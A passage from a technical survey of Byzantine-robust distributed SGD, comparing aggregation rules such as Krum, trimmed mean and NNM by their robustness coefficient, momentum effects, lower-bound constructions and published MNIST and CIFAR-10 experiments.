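instead of its latest gradient $g_t$, where β is between 0 and 1. This is a running average over roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ gradients. If the model barely moves during that time, the noise variance falls by a factor of $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, which is 19 for β = 0.9 and 199 for β = 0.99. A Byzantine worker that pushes in the same direction every round gains nothing from averaging, so its vectors stand out more clearly from the honest ones.

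Momentum reduces the spread that κ multiplies, without changing κ itself. Suppose $\sigma^2=20\,G^2$, $B=0$ and the server uses the median with κ = 1.6. The bound on the squared aggregation error is $33.6\,G^2$ without momentum, $3.3\,G^2$ with β = 0.9 and $1.8\,G^2$ with β = 0.99. The bound cannot fall below $1.6\,G^2$, because averaging over time does not remove differences between the workers' data.

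The running average lags behind the current model because it contains gradients of older models, so the learning rate must shrink as β approaches 1. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues set $\beta=\sqrt{1-24\gamma L}$ with a learning rate γ of order $1/\sqrt T$. They prove that the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen step is at most $36\kappa G^2$ plus terms that vanish as $T$ grows. The noise no longer contributes to the floor, but the $\kappa G^2$ term is 36 times as large as with exact gradients.

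*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* applies momentum at the server, after aggregation, rather than at the workers, so that devices that participate only occasionally need not store anything. The rule then still receives the full noise, and the method remains permutation-invariant, so the 2021 lower bound applies to it. The paper's objection to worker momentum is that the workers' running averages drift apart when their data differ. That drift is limited if the heterogeneity condition holds with $B=0$. The mean square of a running average of deviations is at most the average of their mean squares, so heterogeneity still contributes at most $G^2$ to the spread.

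Worker momentum also requires the same workers to be Byzantine throughout. If the attackers can take over different workers in each round, past vectors don't help identify the honest workers, and Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their lower bound then holds for all methods. Registering participants in advance prevents a simpler version of this attack, in which one attacker keeps returning under new names.

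### How tight the stochastic guarantees are

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analyse noisy training under the condition with both $G$ and $B$. Up to constants, the floors for the mean squared gradient are

$$\frac{\kappa(G^2+\sigma^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{ without momentum, and }\ \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{ with it.}$$

To show that these bounds are tight, they construct a rule that makes the largest error its coefficient allows, always in the harmful direction. It has two workers, neither of them Byzantine, and one parameter. The losses are

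$$Q_1(x)=\tfrac{\mu+a}{2}x^2+bx,\qquad Q_2(x)=\tfrac{\mu-a}{2}x^2-bx ,$$

so the average loss is $\mu x^2/2$, with its minimum at 0. The rule returns the mean gradient minus $\sqrt\kappa$ times half the difference between the first gradient and the second. This is simply a weighted average that favours the second worker. Training with it is exact gradient descent on a different loss, whose minimum lies at $\sqrt\kappa\,b/(\mu-\sqrt\kappa\,a)$. Momentum does not help, because the workers' running averages have the same imbalance.

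Ruan and colleagues choose $a=\frac{\sqrt3}{2}B\mu$ and $b=G/2$, which gives a squared gradient of at least $\frac{\kappa G^2}{8}\big/\bigl(1-\frac34\kappa B^2\bigr)$. This stays finite as $\kappa B^2$ approaches 1, while the upper bound grows without limit, so their choice does not prove that the upper bound is tight near the threshold. Choosing $a=\sqrt\kappa B^2\mu$ and $b=G\sqrt{1-\kappa B^2}$ does prove it, because the losses still satisfy the heterogeneity condition and the squared gradient at the resting point is exactly $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$.

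The second construction concerns noise. With $B=0$ and κ = 1, it amounts to a rule that returns the smaller of two gradients. If each worker's noise is +σ or −σ with equal probability, the smaller value averages σ/2 below the true gradient. The model then settles where the squared gradient is $\sigma^2/4$, even though the two workers have identical losses.

Both results show that a proof using only κ cannot improve the floor by more than a constant factor. Neither shows that a particular rule performs this badly, and the constructed rules face no Byzantine workers. The earlier example with 13 identical gradients shows that the trimmed mean does perform this badly when the gradients are exact.

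The proof for momentum covers only $\kappa B^2<1/56$, where the factor $1/(1-\kappa B^2)$ is less than 1.02. For the trimmed mean with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, this means $B^2$ must be below 0.04, whereas the limit with exact gradients is 2.25. It is therefore an open question whether training with momentum can also tolerate every Byzantine fraction up to $1/(2+B^2)$.

To separate the two sources of error, Ruan and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 17 workers with no attackers. When the workers had similar data and used batches of one image, robust training did much worse than plain averaging, but momentum nearly closed the gap. When their data was very different and they used batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference, and robust training still did clearly worse.

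## Checking the ranking against experiments

A smaller coefficient guarantees a smaller worst-case error in each round, but it does not necessarily produce a better model. *Fixing by Mixing* provides the most detailed evidence on whether it does. Allouah and colleagues trained image classifiers under several attacks and compared four rules with and without mixing.

### The 2023 experiment with handwritten digits

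The main test used 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. They trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits for 800 steps, with batches of 25 images and worker momentum with β = 0.9. Allouah and colleagues divided the images very unequally, so a typical worker held only a few of the ten digits. They repeated every run with five random seeds and used five attacks, which aim to:

- hide among the natural differences between honest vectors,
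- reverse the update, with a strength tuned in each round,
- reverse the update, with a fixed strength,
- teach the model wrong labels,
- give one honest worker too much influence.

Like the other tuned attack, the hiding attack searches in every round for the strength that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average.

The table gives the highest test accuracy reached in each run, in per cent, averaged over the seeds. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0%, and random guessing would give about 10%.

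| Rule | Hide | Reverse, tuned | Reverse, fixed | Wrong labels | One worker | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 10.3 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 86.8 | 10.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 68.7 | 19.5 | 28.0 | 33.3 | 64.0 | 19.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2 | 70.0 | 27.5 | 36.9 | 89.8 | 27.5 |
| Geometric median | 92.0 | 65.6 | 57.9 | 93.9 | 96.9 | 57.9 |
| Bucketing + Krum | 44.8 | 36.1 | 47.5 | 56.2 | 94.9 | 36.1 |
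| Bucketing + geometric median | 39.8 | 44.7 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 39.8 |
| Bucketing + median or trimmed mean | 55.9 | 42.8 | 51.0 | 70.2 | 94.4 | 42.8 |
| NNM + Krum | 78.3 | 70.1 | 82.4 | 93.1 | 97.7 | 70.1 |
| NNM + coordinate-wise median | 80.5 | 75.2 | 85.1 | 93.4 | 97.4 | 75.2 |
| NNM + geometric median | 81.3 | 75.3 | 86.3 | 94.2 | 97.2 | 75.3 |
| NNM + trimmed mean | 79.0 | 79.9 | 84.8 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 79.0 |

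The two coordinate-wise rules share a row for bucketing because they give the same result on nine groups when four may be contaminated. Results varied between seeds by as much as ±21 points for some entries, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

### Where coefficient and accuracy agree

Krum has the largest coefficient of the four unmixed rules, at least 3.57, and the lowest accuracy in the last column. Comparing the trimmed mean with the coordinate-wise median is more informative because the two rules differ only in how much they trim. The median drops eight values at each end and has a coefficient of 1.6, while the trimmed mean drops four and has a coefficient of 0.44. The trimmed mean did better under four attacks, by 50 points in one case, and half a point worse under the fifth.

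The experiments clearly do not match the ranking in two ways. The geometric median's coefficient is at least 1.6, yet its lowest accuracy was 30 points above the trimmed mean's. NNM gives no better guarantee with these numbers of workers, yet it raised the lowest accuracy of every rule, by 17 points for the geometric median and by 52 to 60 points for the others. Under the hiding attack, however, it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%.

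Loose bounds cannot explain either mismatch. The trimmed mean's coefficient is exact, and the geometric median's is certainly larger. NNM at least quadruples the trimmed mean's coefficient, yet it nearly tripled the rule's lowest accuracy.

### Typical inputs can reverse the order

An artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the 13 honest workers sends a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 everywhere else, an extreme case of workers whose data have nothing in common. The four Byzantine workers do the same in four other coordinates. The honest average has 1/13 in each of the 13 honest coordinates, so its squared length is 1/13, a twelfth of the honest spread.

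In each coordinate, only one worker sends a nonzero value. The trimmed mean always drops that value, so it returns the zero vector and training stops, even though its squared error is only a twelfth of the spread, far less than its coefficient allows. By symmetry, the geometric median is the mean of all 17 vectors, so it keeps 13/17 of the honest average.

NNM replaces each vector with the mean of 13 vectors. If it breaks ties evenly, 13 of the 17 mixed vectors contain 1/13 in any given coordinate, so the trimmed mean now returns 1/13 there. The next table gives the squared error divided by the squared length of the honest average. When this ratio is below 1, a step with learning rate $1/L$ is certain to lower the loss. The last two columns repeat the measured accuracies under the wrong-label attack.

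| Rule | Example, alone | Example, with NNM | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | at least 12 | at most 0.62 | 12.8 | 93.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 0.31 | 33.3 | 93.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 0.31 | 36.9 | 94.8 |
| Geometric median | 0.24 | 0.24 | 93.9 | 94.2 |

The pattern in the example is very similar to the one in the experiment, but real gradients overlap more than these vectors do, and the match does not prove that the same mechanism was at work. The example also fails to explain the results for the fixed-strength reversal attack. Under that attack, the geometric median does slightly worse than the trimmed mean on the example's honest vectors, but it led by 30 points in the experiment.

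In this example, the data differ so much that no rule's κ can guarantee that the loss falls. That guarantee requires κ below 1/12, but with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, no rule can have κ below 0.44. Ranking the rules by κ here compares guarantees that are all too weak to apply, so the result depends on how the rules treat ordinary inputs.

### The result depends on the list of attacks

A rule's lowest accuracy across a fixed list of attacks is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst possible attack, because adding an attack can lower that minimum but never raise it. The geometric median's 57.9% may therefore partly reflect the lack of an attack designed for it.

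The list of attacks also affects the order of the rules. The honest spread in a given round does not depend on the attack, so the two tuned attacks are in effect designed to maximise the ratio that κ bounds. Under these two alone, the lowest accuracies are 70.0% for the trimmed mean, 65.6% for the geometric median, 19.5% for the coordinate-wise median and 10.2% for Krum. The trimmed mean, which has the smallest coefficient, now comes first, although its lead over the geometric median is well within the variation between seeds. The large gap between the two medians remains, and their coefficients do not predict it.

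Even a tuned attack need not be the worst over a whole run. The trimmed mean reached 70.0% against the tuned reversal attack but only 27.5% against the fixed one. If the tuned attack's search range included the fixed attack's strength, it would cause at least as large an error whenever both faced the same honest vectors. But the two runs soon produce different models, and causing the largest error in each round does not necessarily cause the most harm overall.

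### Accuracy and the guarantee measure different things

The convergence theorems bound the gradient of the average honest loss. The experiment instead reports the highest test accuracy reached at any of the 800 steps, so a run that peaks early and then collapses still gets a high score. A server could identify that step only if it had clean test data. The table cannot show how much this choice of measure affects the ranking.

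Allouah and colleagues also clip gradients at a fixed length (2 for MNIST), which they suspect helps robust aggregation. The coefficients therefore apply to the clipped vectors, not the original gradients. Every rule receives clipped gradients, but clipping may help some rules more than others.

Noise from small batches is unlikely to be the main reason for NNM's advantage. Allouah and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with gradients computed on all of each worker's data and reported the same observations.

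### Measuring the ratio during training

The coefficient κ bounds the ratio $r_t$ of squared error to honest spread, so a more direct check is to compute $r_t$ at every step $t$. If workers use momentum, both quantities are computed from the momentum vectors they send. The check is possible only in a simulation, where the experimenter knows which workers are honest. If $r_t$ exceeds a proven coefficient by more than rounding error, either the code or the proof is wrong. If it stays far below the exact coefficient, the attack is not producing the rule's worst inputs.

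Allouah and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with moderately unequal data, 2 Byzantine workers and the two tuned attacks. They plotted the square root of $r_t$, so a plotted value of 0.5 means a coefficient of 0.25. As noted earlier, NNM kept the ratio lower and steadier than bucketing did in these runs.

The accuracies are consistent with the ranking, but how much a lower ratio helped depended on the attack. Under the hiding attack, bucketing with either median ended near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while NNM did far better with every rule. Under the tuned reversal attack, all the methods reached good accuracy, and NNM mainly reached it faster.

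Bucketing still performed poorly against the hiding attack when the data were more similar. Accuracy stayed at 10% with the coordinate-wise median and barely reached 30% with the geometric median. With moderately unequal data, Krum did better than either median after bucketing, although its coefficient on the five groups is at least as large as the coordinate-wise median's. Krum's accuracy after bucketing was still lower and much more variable than that of any rule with NNM.

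These plots compare two mixing steps, so they do not explain why the geometric median beat the trimmed mean on MNIST. Explaining that result would require $r_t$ for the unmixed rules and the squared error divided by the squared length of the honest average. In the artificial example, the trimmed mean's $r_t$ is only 0.083, but its error is large compared with the update.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

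Gaucher and colleagues tested a simpler model, logistic regression on MNIST. Its training loss has a single minimum, so they could measure the excess loss that the theorems bound rather than rely on accuracy as a proxy. In one experiment with 40 honest workers and one Byzantine worker, the loss levelled off above its minimum, as the theory predicts. Across their experiments, the remaining gap grew with the Byzantine fraction and with the differences between the workers' data.

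This supports the general form of the guarantee, but most of the runs use only the adaptive Huber estimator, so they do not compare rules. An appendix tests that estimator alongside the trimmed mean, Krum and the covariance-agnostic filter. The rules are easier to compare in groups with few Byzantine workers because their coefficients differ more. With one Byzantine worker among 41, the trimmed mean's coefficient is 0.026 and Krum's is at least 1.1.

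The evidence on Krum and MultiKrum agrees with the ranking. MultiKrum has the smaller coefficient, and Bareilles and colleagues report that it was both more robust and faster in all the comparisons they cite, which come from four papers, including the original Krum paper. However, MultiKrum's averaging also reduces ordinary noise, which could explain much of its speed. Bareilles and colleagues plot only their theoretical bounds, so we cannot use their figures to separate the effect of the smaller coefficient from that of the noise reduction.

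*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* reports faster training and higher accuracy in most of its tests on two image data sets and one short-text data set. The method is only as resilient as the underlying aggregation rule. The constants in the paper's direction-based criterion depend on the attack and on the true gradient, which is unknown. The paper shows how to estimate these constants in simulation, but recommends choosing the step size and momentum through trial runs in practice.

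A cleaner test of κ would vary the coefficient within one type of rule. The trimmed mean allows this, since its coefficient rises from 0.44 to 1.60 as the number of values dropped at each end increases from four to eight. The 2023 table covers only the two ends of this range. Running all five settings with the same seeds and attacks, and recording $r_t$ at every step, would show whether accuracy falls steadily as the coefficient rises. These experiments could start from ByzFL, the 2025 software library on which Gaucher and colleagues built their code.
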